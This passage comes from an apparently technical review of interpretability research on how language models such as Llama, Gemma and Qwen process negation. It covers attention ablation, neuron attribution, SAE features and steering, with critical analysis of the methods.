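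The researchers sank every attention block from a given layer to the end of the model, trying each starting layer in turn. In Llama-3.1, starting at layer 17 raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%, and Mistral gained even more. The exact figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best starting layer using the same prompts on which they report the gain, but accuracy rose in all six models. Affirmative accuracy was already close to normal at the starting layer that was best for negation, so the later attention blocks did little for affirmative prompts but considerably harmed performance on negated ones.

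A cruder test read the answer directly from an intermediate layer, skipping all later attention and MLP blocks. It gave a smaller gain, raising Llama's accuracy on negated prompts only to 53.6%. This suggests that the later MLPs help with negation once the shortcut attention is removed.

The bias seems to develop early in training. In released snapshots of OLMo-2 from different stages of its training, accuracy on negated prompts first falls sharply and then partly recovers, whereas guessing would keep it near 50%. The shortcut heads favour the affirmative answer as a default, much as the LSTMs defaulted to the singular when their plural units were removed.

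Competition from shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, since about a third of Llama's answers were still wrong after the ablation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* argues that the negation mechanism itself can be too weak or can favour the original answer. The two explanations are compatible. If support for "frog" competes with a correction for "not", the model can answer wrongly because the support is too strong or because the correction is too weak.

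### One prompt, layer by layer

A prompt about things that are not gases at room temperature illustrates the mechanism that Zhou and colleagues propose for Llama.

Early attention copies information about "not" to the position of the negated phrase. To detect this information, the researchers collected activations at the last token of Y, such as "gas". They reduced each activation to the two dimensions along which the data varied most, then found the direction that best separated negated from affirmative prompts. They kept the best direction found at any layer and measured how far each layer's activations extended along it. By layer 4, this measurement alone classified held-out prompts almost perfectly.

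The same direction worked for gases, amphibians and operating systems, so the mark appears to be shared between concepts. But the cue comes just before Y in these prompts, so the direction might only indicate that the word "not" appeared recently. Measuring it at "rich" in "The man who is not tall is rich" would test this, because "rich" comes soon after "not" but is outside the scope of the negation. The researchers also don't specify whether they kept all four wordings of a question together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, the classifier may have seen many of the test concepts during training.

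Another attention step has to carry the information to the last token, where the model predicts the next word. The researchers looked for this step with two interventions on small groups of neighbouring layers. In the first, a form of activation patching, they replaced the attention outputs at the last token of the negated prompt with those from the affirmative prompt and counted how often the preferred answer flipped. In the second, they sank the attention in those layers.

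Each method covers a weakness of the other. Activations patched in from the affirmative run might flip the answer because they bring in the word "frog", even if the activations they replaced carried nothing important. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning about learned subspaces, which may change the output as predicted because they carry a correlated feature. Sinking brings in nothing from another prompt, so a new error is better evidence that the model has lost something it needed.

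Both methods pointed to the middle layers in both models. In Llama, disabling attention around layer 14 reduced accuracy the most. Disabling it around layer 17 improved accuracy, so the attention there undermines negation. Disabling it much later made little difference.

The result is localised to a group of layers, which is a much larger unit than a single head. Zhou and colleagues tested several layers together because heads with overlapping functions could compensate for one another, so the experiment gives no estimate of how many heads are involved.

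A separate study, *How Language Models Compute Negation*, supports this general route. It found that Gemma-3 and Qwen3 first combine negation with information about the relation in a factual question, such as "capital of". The combined information reaches the last token only afterward, in the middle-to-late layers. The study concludes that these models do not compute negation with a single late switch at the point of prediction.

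After middle-layer attention has promoted "solid", the later MLPs, roughly in layers 17 to 25, turn this into specific answers. One SAE feature in layer 22 promotes "metal", "silver" and "metallic".

### Reading words from the middle of a model

The claim that attention promotes "solid" comes from a technique called the logit lens. A model normally turns only its final vector into word scores. The logit lens applies the same operation to an intermediate vector x:

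$$\text{scores}(x) = \text{LN}(x)\,W_U,$$

where LN is the final normalisation step and W_U is the matrix that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Because the residual stream is a sum, x can also be the output of a single attention block. The highest-scoring words are the ones that this output promotes directly, and the lowest-scoring are the ones it suppresses.

The logit lens leaves out whatever later layers do with x. Its top predictions are also unreliable in early layers, because the final matrix does not fit the representations there (*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, 2025). Zhou and colleagues used it on layers 10 to 18, where this problem is less severe.

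For each negated prompt, Zhou and colleagues took the ten words that each of these nine attention blocks promoted most at the last token. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then judged whether any of the words were related to "not Y". It found at least one in over 80% of the examples. When Y was "in Asia", attention promoted "America", and when Y was "located near the ocean", it promoted "inland". They repeated the procedure with the lowest-scoring words and found evidence in over 30% of examples that attention suppressed Y. When Y was "Europe", these words included "Europeans" and "european". Both counts peaked at layer 14, and Mistral showed a similar pattern. They conclude that the models both construct a meaning for "not Y" and suppress Y, and that construction plays the larger part.

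The first half of that conclusion is more secure than the second. Nine layers with ten words each give the annotator 90 chances to find a match. If it wrongly accepted just 2% of unrelated words, independently of one another, it would find at least one in

$$1 - 0.98^{90} \approx 84\%$$

of the examples. The researchers instructed it to leave out doubtful cases, but they do not report how often it found "not Y" words in the affirmative prompts, which would give a baseline.

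That comparison would also address a more basic problem, which is that the annotator could count anything logically incompatible with Y. In the amphibian prompt, this includes "dog", "cat" and nearly every other animal. But under the suppression hypothesis, the model first promotes animals in general, so those words could appear without any representation of "not an amphibian". The peak at layer 14 makes it unlikely that random annotator errors explain the whole result, but it doesn't rule out this general promotion of animals, since information about X might reach the last token in the same layer.

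The comparison between 80% and 30% is also uneven. Far more words fit "not an amphibian" than fit "amphibian", so the annotator could more easily find matches when it looked for construction. A head can also reduce support for Y without pushing any word down, by attending less to Y and so promoting its associated words less. *How Language Models Compute Negation* reports a mechanism of this kind, in which the models attend less to the subject of a factual question. A search among the lowest-scoring words would miss it, so the 30% figure may underestimate suppression.

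### Features for Windows and metal

To find out which parts of the network promote the final answer, Zhou and colleagues gave each component a contrastive score. Let d be the vocabulary vector for "dog" minus the one for "frog". The score of a component with output x is

$$\text{LN}(x_{\text{negated}}) \cdot d - \text{LN}(x_{\text{affirmative}}) \cdot d,$$

or how much more it favours "dog" in the negated run. They calculated a second version that compared the normal negated run with one in which they had disabled attention, and kept the MLPs that ranked in the top ten on both. They then divided the outputs of those MLPs into features using an existing set of sparse autoencoders for Llama.

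In a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, a feature in layer 21 promoted "Win", "Windows" and ".exe". For things that are not biodegradable, a feature promoted "plastic", "trash" and "litter". For places not in Asia, a feature promoted "England", "London" and "USA". None of these features stands for negation. The Windows feature would presumably also be active in an ordinary sentence about Windows, and it would not help with "not a gas".

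The researchers inspected 50 features in each of about 20 samples and found only 13 interpretable features that promoted a suitable answer. These came from 8 of the samples. In the others, either the features made no sense or the effect lay in the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The examples show that the proposed last step can happen, but not that it usually does.

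The search was also unlikely to find a feature for negation itself, because it ranked features by how directly they favoured one answer over another. A general negation feature wouldn't be expected to favour "Windows" over "Linux". It would work by changing what later components do with "open source", which this score doesn't measure. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, selected features that were more active on negated text, and found one in Llama-3.1 that responds to negation itself.

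### A shared mark with different results

The study suggests that the model represents negation in two ways. At the position of Y, it appears to mark polarity along the same direction for every phrase, so on suitably chosen axes polarity would have something close to its own unit. By the end of the prompt, none of the features that Zhou and colleagues found represents negation in general. Each negated phrase instead activates representations of other concepts, such as metal or plastic, that the model also uses for other purposes.

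This fits Collins and Jin's argument that a local code suits a variable with few values. It also suggests how a model could work without a separate unit for every phrase that can follow "not", though it might lose some of the meaning. "Windows" is only one operating system that isn't open source, and "America" is only one place outside Asia. A list of promoted words can't show whether the model represents the whole category or only a familiar member of it.

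Nor does a direction that separates the prompts almost perfectly imply that there is a negation neuron. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates. Imagine that negation shifts each of them by only a tenth of its standard deviation, with independent noise. Any one coordinate would then classify about 52% of balanced examples correctly. But adding them all up, with the signs aligned, gives a separation of

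$$0.1 \times \sqrt{4096} = 6.4$$

standard deviations, enough to classify more than 99.9% correctly. The result at layer 4 is equally compatible with this extreme case and with a mark that sits on a single coordinate. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how the effect spreads over individual neurons, as *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* does for Gemma 3.

They also tested only explicit cues such as "not", "no" and "cannot", and left "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody" for future work. The mark could therefore be specific to a small group of words rather than general to negation. Nor did the researchers test whether it affects the model's answers, because they only read the direction and did not add it to an affirmative phrase or remove it from a negated one. Their causal evidence starts at a later stage, where attention in the middle layers carries information to the end of the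 prompt.

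## Gemma 3: how many neurons does a negated answer depend on?

The experiments on Llama and Mistral identified a direction that marks polarity and a group of layers that carry the information forward, but did not include a count of neurons. The most direct count comes from *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, a 2026 study by Jongwook Yoon, Jongwon Lim and colleagues at Seoul National University. They worked mainly with Gemma 3-12B, an open model from Google with about 12 billion parameters, and tested a direction, attention heads and MLP neurons. They measured the last step in handling a negation, in which the model arrives at a different answer.

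### How often models repeat the original answer

The researchers took questions from six benchmarks about facts, reasoning and images, and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city except Madrid is a good answer. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model from OpenAI, check each question for grammar, ambiguity and scope. This removed 17% of the pairs of original and negated questions, many of them because "never" added a meaning about time, and left 105,048 pairs.

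They then tested eight models. For each question a model answered correctly, they recorded whether negating the question changed the answer, and whether the new answer was still the right kind of thing, such as a city.

| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Answer changed under negation | Changed answers of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6 | 39.1 | 94.3 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9 | 47.4 | 96.8 |
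| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8 | 62.6 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2 | 52.9 | 96.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3 | 28.9 | 87.2 |
| OLMo 3-7B | 32.4 | 46.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 48.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 95.3 |

All figures are percentages. Those for Llama and OLMo cover only the four text benchmarks.

The models, including the two closed ones, therefore repeated a correct answer in 37.4% to 71.1% of cases. The question about Spain is odd, and the study has no human scores for comparison, so it isn't clear how many people would misread it. The problem also occurs outside trivia. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation.

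Two patterns in the errors help interpret the neurons. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. They also gave certain answers especially often when questions were negated. For example, a model that tends to answer "Paris" to negated questions about capitals will do well when the question is about Spain and badly when it is about France. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers could compare, the answer changed less often when the original answer was also the one the model tended to give under negation.

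### The route from "not" to the last token

To trace the mechanism, Yoon and colleagues used only questions on which the model succeeded. For Gemma 3-12B, this gave 1,540 held-out pairs. They measured each intervention by its effect on the gap between two answers,

$$g = \log P(\text{alternative}) - \log P(\text{original}),$$

where the alternative is the answer the model gave to the negated question. The gap shift, which is the patch score with the two runs exchanged, is how far an intervention moves g back towards its value on the original question, as a share of the whole difference between the two questions.

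Suppose g is −4 for the original question, where the model prefers "Madrid", and 2 for the negated one, where it prefers "Paris". The gap is 6, so an intervention with a gap shift of 25% lowers g by 1.5, from 2 to 0.5. The model still prefers "Paris", but the same drop would flip the answer for a pair whose g started below 1.5.

The output of an attention block is a sum of contributions from individual tokens. This let the researchers replace only the part that came from, say, "not", using the matching part from the paired question. They did this for four layers at a time and found the largest effects in these places:

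| Contribution replaced | Layers with the largest effect | Gap shift |
|---|---|---|
| From the negation cue to words such as "the capital of" | 8–11 | 15.1% |
| From words such as "the capital of" to the last token | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| From other words in the question to the last token | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| From "Spain" to the last token | 28–31 | 15.6% |
| From the negation cue straight to the last token | any | at most 1.3% |

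Information about negation evidently reaches the last token through the words that specify what kind of answer is wanted, which it affects about 14 layers earlier. The effect of "Spain" comes later still and has a different cause. The information stored at "Spain" changes little, but the last token attends less to it, so the model retrieves "Madrid" less strongly. Since each row comes from a separate intervention, the table does not prove that the steps form a single chain.

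*How Language Models Compute Negation* found the same order of events in Gemma 3 and Qwen3, with no single late switch. It attributes the models' mistakes to the number of steps involved, which it considers a more likely cause than a lack of access to information about negation. Both studies include Gemma 3 and a Qwen model, so their agreement is weaker evidence about other model families.

A negation cell could still exist early on this route, for example a neuron that marks "the capital of" as negated. Neither study reports a neuron count for that stage.

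### A shared direction at the last token

By the middle layers, negation changes the activation at the last token in much the same way for different questions. Yoon and colleagues subtracted each original question's activation from that of its negated version, then averaged these differences over all six benchmarks. At layer 22, the individual differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to this mean. Unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions would have a similarity close to zero. Squaring 0.853 gives 0.73, so about 73% of the squared length of a typical change lies along the shared direction, and the rest varies from question to question.

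Some of the shared part may come from the extra word that most negated questions contain. Adding a neutral word instead, as in "What is really the capital of Spain?", would show how much.

Removing the direction does affect the answer, however. When the researchers subtracted the mean difference from the last token's activation on negated questions, one layer at a time, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. At layer 24 and normal strength, it did so in 41.8% of cases, compared with 4.6% when they reran the questions without the subtraction. The gap shift was 24.6%. This is evidence that the model uses the direction, but it does not test whether adding the direction to an affirmative question would produce a negated answer.

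The result held in Gemma 3-4B, where the share of original answers rose from 13.8% to 40.1%. In Qwen3.5-9B it rose only from 1.1% to 11.6%, with a gap shift close to zero. In Llama 3.1-8B it did not rise when the researchers removed the direction at layer 24. That layer may be too late, since Zhou and colleagues found that attention around layer 14 carries negation to the last token in Llama. In a second experiment on factual questions, removing the direction at layer 14 gave a gap shift of 21.0%.

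In Gemma 3-12B, removing one direction undoes about a quarter of negation's effect on the answer gap. This stage of negation might therefore count as partly localist in terms of directions. But that direction could lie along one coordinate or be spread over thousands, so we need to test the neurons separately.

### Scoring 353,280 neurons

The researchers used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron in the layers after the one where they removed the shared direction. Each score estimates how much the change in the neuron's last-token activation under negation contributes to g. For example, if the activation goes from 0.5 to 2.5 and the slope of g with respect to that activation is 0.1, the score is 0.2. Putting the activation back to 0.5 should then lower g by about 0.2.

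They averaged the scores over the training questions and ranked the neurons. The top 1% (3,533 of 353,280) accounted for 39.7% of the total positive score, and the top 10% accounted for 75.5%. If every neuron had the same score, these shares would be 1% and 10%.

Noise alone would also produce some concentration. If no neuron had a real effect and the scores followed a bell curve centred on zero, the top 1% would still hold about 6.7% of the positive total, and the top 10% about 44%. The figure for the top 1% is better evidence than the figure for the top 10% because it is about six times what noise would give.

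The same figures are evidence against a single cell, since it takes more than 3,500 neurons to reach even 40% of the positive score. The published shares don't show how steeply scores fall among the top-ranked neurons. One neuron could hold several per cent of the total, or the first few hundred could have nearly equal scores.

Scores were spread more evenly across attention heads than across neurons. The top 1% of heads had 4.1% of the total score, and the top 10% had 24.6%. But the researchers scored heads differently, measuring how much their attention weights at the last token changed, regardless of the effect on the answer. Inserting a word slightly changes nearly every head's weights, so even an irrelevant head gets a positive score. The contrast between heads and neurons may therefore come largely from the difference in scoring.

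### Restoring 256 neurons

Attribution scores are only estimates, so the researchers tested the 256 highest-scoring neurons directly. For each held-out negated question, they replaced these neurons' values with those from the original question, at the last token only. They did the same with five attention heads, and compared both with random sets from the same layers.

| Restored in Gemma 3-12B | Gap shift | Random components | Original answer returned |
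|---|---|---|---|
| 256 neurons | 24.7% | 0.1% | 43.6% |
| Five heads | 21.4% | 2.1% | 37.4% |
| Both | 35.2% | 2.2% | 56.3% |

Restoring the 256 neurons, 0.07% of those scored, has about the same effect as subtracting the shared direction from the whole activation at layer 24. The combined effect of neurons and heads is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that these effects partly overlap.

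The random control is weak because most randomly chosen neurons will barely change between the two questions. A stricter control would use neurons that change just as much for another reason, such as when "Spain" becomes "France".

Another experiment tested whether the shared direction works through the chosen heads and neurons. The researchers removed the direction, which pushed the model back towards its original answer, and then set these components to their normal values for the negated question. If the direction works through them, the negated answer should return. In Gemma 3-12B, restoring these values reduced the gap shift from 32.3% to 9.2%, so the components account for roughly 70% of the direction's effect in this test. The table gives results for the other models.

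| Model | Gap shift after removing the direction | After also resetting heads and neurons | Failures that remain after strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 29.4% | 11.6% | 66.7% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 32.3% | 9.2% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 21.0% | 9.3% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.0% | 1.0% | 54.3% |

These figures come from the two factual benchmarks. The values for Gemma differ from the earlier ones because here the researchers kept the interventions on while the model wrote its answer. In all four models, resetting the selected components brought back more negated answers than resetting random ones. The direction's effect in Qwen was small to begin with. The researchers also repeated the simpler restoration test in Gemma 3-4B, where 256 neurons gave a gap shift of 22.0%, compared with −0.3% for random neurons.

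The last column covers questions on which the model had failed by repeating its answer. For these, the researchers strengthened the mechanism by doubling the change that negation causes in the 256 neurons and removing what five heads were bringing in from words such as "Spain". In Gemma 3-12B, the share of repeated answers fell from 100% to 57.6%. Nearly all of this drop came from the neurons. Changing them alone lowered the share to 58.6%, while changing the heads alone lowered it only to 94.9%.

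So the mechanism is often active in failures but too weak. For example, head L31H13's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. Still, more than half of the failures remained after the mechanism was strengthened. The researchers also tested whether these attention paths supported the original answer more strongly in cases that later failed. They did not find this in any of the four models, so the link between confidence and repetition remains a correlation.

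### Agreement seems to need fewer neurons

Whether 256 neurons is a small number depends on how many other abilities require. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B and found that about 200 MLP neurons accounted for nearly all of this behaviour. When they held all the other neurons at their average values, the model still preferred the right verb form about as strongly as before. When they held the 200 at their averages instead, the preference almost disappeared.

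Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found an even smaller circuit in Pythia-1b, where 18 neurons and one attention head carry most of the information about number. They define k₅₀ as the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that are together at least 50% necessary and at least 50% sufficient. Their sufficiency score has the same form as the gap shift, so Gemma's 256 neurons would score 24.7%, well below the 50% threshold.

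By this comparison, a negated answer depends on more neurons than a verb ending does. That makes sense because agreement has only two outcomes, while the answer to a negated question can be a city, a colour or a person's name. But the comparison is rough, partly because Gemma 3-12B is about 12 times the size of Pythia-1b. The negation study also changed neurons only at the last token and in later layers, so it did not measure what neurons do at earlier words such as "not" or "the capital of".

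The ranking method also matters. Both agreement studies used relevance patching (RelP), which treats the network's nonlinear steps as fixed when it calculates the slopes. Arora and colleagues found smaller circuits for the same behaviour with RelP than with an older gradient method. Yoon and colleagues used ordinary attribution patching, which can misjudge a neuron when the effect of changing it is not linear. A better ranking might find a different 256 neurons with a larger effect, so the best 256 would have an effect of at least 24.7%.

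The count may not be stable within one model. Yao and colleagues measured k₅₀ at the subject of the sentence throughout Pythia-1b's training. It was 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000, although the model had already learned agreement by step 2,000. The count could likewise differ between two finished versions of Gemma that handle negation equally well.

### Neurons for negation or neurons for "Paris"?

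A neuron gets a high score in the Gemma study if the change in its activation raises the alternative answer relative to the original. A neuron that represents negation could do this indirectly, through its effect on later layers, while one that simply promotes "Paris" could do it directly. The score does not distinguish between these two kinds of neuron, but most of the evidence suggests that many of the 256 neurons are closer to the second.

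One reason is that the important neurons vary with the question. Yoon and colleagues made a separate list of the top 256 neurons for each of 72 relations, or types of question, that had at least eight training pairs. On average, only 21.5% of the neurons on such a list, or about 55, were also among the top 256 overall. Chance alone would give far less than one, so relations do share some important neurons, but about 200 neurons on a typical list are not in the overall top 256. With as few as eight pairs per relation, noise would also reduce the overlap. Comparing lists made from two halves of a single relation's data would show how much overlap to expect when only chance differs.

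When the researchers converted the neurons' outputs into word scores, the outputs tended to favour similar answers within a category, whatever the original answer had been. The researchers also used Distributed Alignment Search to train a subspace of four directions to control which member of a category the model prefers. In this subspace, negation pushed the activations in a similar direction for questions with different original answers, and that direction favoured the model's usual answer under negation. This explains why a model that can avoid "Madrid" may still answer "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of France.

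However, this set of neurons contributes to both suppression and construction, in Zhou and colleagues' terms. Restoring the neurons raised the log-probability of the original answer by 4.05 and lowered that of the alternative by 2.47, so most of the change in the gap came from the original answer. Doubling their response to negation lowered the original answer's log-probability by 8.26, but also lowered the alternative's by 1.06. The set could contain some neurons that suppress "Madrid" and others that promote "Paris", or individual neurons that do both.

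To find out whether any of them represents negation, an experimenter would have to record each neuron on questions for which the possible explanations predict different activity. The table gives the expected activity of three kinds of neuron at the last token, assuming the model gives the answer shown.

| Question and answer | Negation neuron | "Paris" neuron | Neuron for negated questions about capitals |
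|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Spain? Madrid | off | off | off |
| What is not the capital of Spain? Paris | on | on | on |
| What is the capital of France? Paris | off | on | off |
| What is not the colour of the shirt? Red | on | off | off |

The study's score compares pairs like the first two rows, where all three neurons behave the same way. The third row identifies a neuron that promotes "Paris" whether or not the question is negated, and the fourth identifies one that handles negation only for capitals. The benchmark already contains all these kinds of questions, so the test would need no new data. The best neurons to start with are those on the lists for many relations.

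Questions about made-up things would eliminate the influence of answers the model already tends to give, such as "Paris". Tariq and colleagues built such a data set to isolate logical negation in Gemma-2-27B, but they examined SAE features, not neurons. To count as a grandmother cell for negation, a neuron that passed these tests would also have to be inactive on ordinary affirmative text, and disabling it would have to leave the model's answers to affirmative questions intact. The Gemma 3 experiments intervened on at least 64 neurons at a time, so no one has yet reported what a single one of them does.

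## Translation: one feature that turns negation on and off

Gemma 3-12B changed its correct answer only 47% of the time when researchers negated the question, but it translates negated sentences reliably. In an October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues tested it and five other open models on sentences adapted from a standard translation benchmark. All six kept the right polarity at least 97% of the time when translating from English and at least 93% of the time when translating into English.

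Translation is an easier test of negation than answering questions. To translate "This is not a gas", a model has to notice the negation and keep it attached to the right phrase, but it doesn't have to work out that the thing might be solid. The experiments therefore concern detecting the negation cue and marking the phrase it applies to, the two jobs for which a localist code is most plausible. They tested SAE features and directions in the residual stream, and they provide the strongest evidence so far for something like a negation cell.

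### Adding and subtracting negation

The researchers generated 350 pairs of short sentences in each of four languages, such as "He is happy with the price" and "He is not happy with the price". The sentences in each pair differ only in the negation marker, which is always "not" in English, "ne … pas" in French, "không" in Vietnamese and "不" in Chinese. They used 150 pairs to find a direction, 100 to choose settings and 100 for the final test, and no predicate (the verb or adjective that the marker negates) appeared in more than one set.

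For each model and language, the direction d was the mean difference between activations at the negated predicate and at the same word in the affirmative sentence. While the model translated a test sentence, the researchers added a multiple of d to every token of the source sentence at one layer to introduce negation, or subtracted it to remove negation. The multiple was 2, 4 or 6, whichever had worked best on the second set of pairs.

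An intervention counted as a success only if the translation had the opposite polarity, was in the right language, did not become repetitive, and resembled the model's normal translation of the opposite sentence. For Gemma 3-4B, human judges agreed with the automatic scoring on 96.5% of 800 translations and found only one false success.

Depending on the model and language, steering added negation in 60% to 99% of cases and removed it in 74.5% to 100%. Random directions of the same length never added negation in the median run, and they removed it in at most 8% of cases. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a random disturbance can make a model drop a negation marker but not insert one.

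They also trained linear probes, which read polarity perfectly from a wide range of middle layers. Steering worked well in a narrower range, so negation is still readable in some layers where pushing along the direction has little effect on the translation.

### From one language to another

The direction found with English sentences also worked in the other languages. Across the six models, it added negation in 48% to 100% of cases and removed it in 77% to 99%. The average success rate for transfers across all combinations of languages was at least 79.7% in every model. French directions transferred worst. In Llama, the French direction removed negation from only 43% of English sentences and 49% of Chinese ones.

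The negation directions from different languages had cosine similarities of 0.48 to 0.82, so they were related but not identical. A model could have one component of negation that all the languages share, plus something specific to each language.

In Gemma, the researchers had to correct these similarities for a coordinate that could easily be mistaken for a negation cell. In the 4B model, a single coordinate of the residual stream accounted for 86% to 93% of the squared length of each language's direction. Including it raised the average similarity between languages from 0.64 to 0.96. But when the researchers deleted it from the direction and rescaled the rest to the original length, success rates changed by only 0.4 percentage points on average.

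That test shows that the other coordinates are enough to control polarity, but the large one may still contribute. Restoring the vector's length after removing the large coordinate made all the others about 2.6 to 3.7 times larger, which could have compensated for the loss. Even so, a coordinate can change far more than any other under negation without being needed to steer it.

The effect also extended to words other than "not". In 44 cases, a model translated a negated Chinese sentence with a word such as "unwilling", "dissatisfied" or "rarely". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 30 of them (68%), so that "We are unwilling to participate" became "We want to participate". The steering must have changed how the model interpreted the source sentence, since there was no English "not" to suppress. However, the Chinese sentences still contained explicit markers of negation, as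 in "不愿意" ("unwilling", literally "not willing"). The result doesn't show that the direction works for words whose negative meaning has no separate marker, such as "reluctant" or "lack".

### Finding a single feature

The direction d could combine many separate components. A sparse autoencoder offers a way to divide it up, because averaging the reconstructions of the activations gives

$$d = \sum_i \delta_i f_i + e,$$

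where $f_i$ is the vector of feature i, $\delta_i$ is how much more active the feature is on negated sentences than on affirmative ones, and e is the part of the difference that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Nguyen and colleagues asked whether one term of this sum could do the work of the whole.

They searched the three models for which they used public dictionaries: Gemma 3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1-8B. At each layer, they ranked the features by $\delta_i$ on English sentences and steered with the top ten together. This worked in three layers of Gemma, five of Qwen and two of Llama. They then tested the ten features from each of those layers individually, again in English, and kept the best one in each model. Only a small fraction of the candidates controlled polarity well.

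The table compares these features with the dense direction, d. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of sentences in which steering with d succeeded, and the second is the percentage for steering with the single feature.

| Model and task | English | Vietnamese | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, adding negation | 98.0 / 96.0 | 83.0 / 91.0 | 92.0 / 97.0 | 99.0 / 95.0 |
| Gemma, removing it | 88.0 / 91.0 | 95.9 / 95.9 | 94.0 / 95.0 | 97.9 / 94.8 |
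| Qwen, adding negation | 98.0 / 97.0 | 97.0 / 93.0 | 95.0 / 99.0 | 99.0 / 96.0 |
| Qwen, removing it | 93.0 / 95.0 | 93.9 / 93.9 | 98.0 / 97.0 | 94.5 / 97.8 |
| Llama, adding negation | 94.9 / 83.8 | 86.0 / 72.0 | 87.0 / 87.0 | 95.0 / 90.0 |
| Llama, removing it | 91.0 / 91.0 | 74.5 / 57.1 | 95.0 / 92.0 | 95.8 / 82.3 |

In Gemma and Qwen, one feature does about as well as the dense direction, even though the researchers chose the feature using only English and calculated a separate direction for each language. These features also worked in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, with success rates of at least 86.9% in both models. On 216 longer sentences adapted from the FLORES-200 benchmark, the single features removed negation at least 91.6% of the time in all three models. Llama's feature was less reliable at adding negation, succeeding 67.9% of the time in French and 62.9% in Chinese.

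The comparison may slightly favor the Gemma feature. The researchers scaled each feature's vector to the length of the dense direction at the multiple that worked best in English. In layer 10, a coordinate with little effect supplies most of the dense direction's length. If the same is true in layer 4, where the feature is, then the feature's vector changed the coordinates that matter more than the dense direction did.

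### What the three features respond to

Nguyen and colleagues recorded where each feature was active in the 150 pairs for each language. The table lists some of the most frequent tokens and how many times the feature was active on each in negated and affirmative sentences.

| Feature | English | Vietnamese | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 4 | "not" 132 / 0; "cannot" 18 / 0 | "không" 150 / 0; "tôi" (I) 44 / 44 | "pas" 150 / 0 | "不" 78 / 0; "很" (very) 3 / 41 |
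| Qwen, layer 10 | "not" 132 / 0; full stop 107 / 0 | "không" 150 / 0 | "pas" 150 / 0; full stop 125 / 0 | "不" 37 / 0; full stop 18 / 0 |
| Llama, layer 13 | full stop 83 / 0 | "thích" (like) 3 / 0 | "pas" 69 / 0; full stop 31 / 0 | "喜欢" (like) 18 / 0 |

The Gemma feature mainly detects negation cues. The Llama feature is active on words inside a negated sentence, so it is closer to a marker of the negated phrase. The Qwen feature does both. In this sense, the three models do not have the same negation feature.

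The Gemma feature is also active in some sentences without negation. It is active on the Vietnamese word for "I" just as often in affirmative sentences as in negated ones. In Chinese affirmative sentences, it is often active on "很", which stands where "不" would be in the negated version. This suggests that it responds partly to position in the sentence, one of the rival explanations to rule out before calling a feature a negation cell. The counts include weak activity, though, so the feature may respond much more strongly to real negation cues.

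The Qwen feature looks cleaner, since it is inactive on all the listed tokens in affirmative sentences. But the test is narrow because it uses one negation marker per language and nearly always compares a sentence containing that marker with the same sentence without it. The data can't show how the feature responds to "never", "nobody" or "not only", or how often it is active in ordinary text. Activity on the full stop also doesn't show whether the feature marks only the negated phrase or stays on after any negation. In "The bus that is not red is late", a feature that marks only the negated phrase should be off by the end.

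### Do languages share their negation features?

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) had already compared SAE features across 23 languages in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They trained their own SAEs for layer 16 of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. For each language and grammatical concept, they trained a probe and found the 32 features that most influenced its predictions. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features that the languages' lists had in common by the number of different features that appear on any of them.

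The overlap reached 50% for some concepts. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Nguyen and colleagues cite this study as having found only weak sharing for negation. In their text, Brinkmann and colleagues make the more limited claim that negative polarity was one of the few concepts for which the overlap differed between the two models.

Even if the overlap was low, it would not contradict the steering results. Suppose that two languages share their most important negation feature but none of the other 31 on their lists. The overlap is then

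$$\frac{1}{32 + 32 - 1} \approx 1.6\%,$$

although steering with the shared feature might work perfectly in both. Brinkmann and colleagues themselves observed that a few features had most of the effect on a probe, followed by a long tail of features with small effects. A list of 32 gives the tail as much weight as the leaders.

The studies also differed in what they examined. Layer 16 is later than any layer where Nguyen and colleagues found features that could control polarity in Llama. Brinkmann and colleagues used natural sentences with grammatical annotations, in which "negative polarity" can cover different devices in different languages, such as a separate word in English and a verb prefix in Czech. The minimal pairs, by contrast, used one independent marker per language, which makes the languages look more alike. Brinkmann and colleagues ranked features by their effect on a probe,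 and noticed that some features with a large effect on the probe did not have a similar effect on the model's output. They steered number, gender and tense during translation, but not negation.

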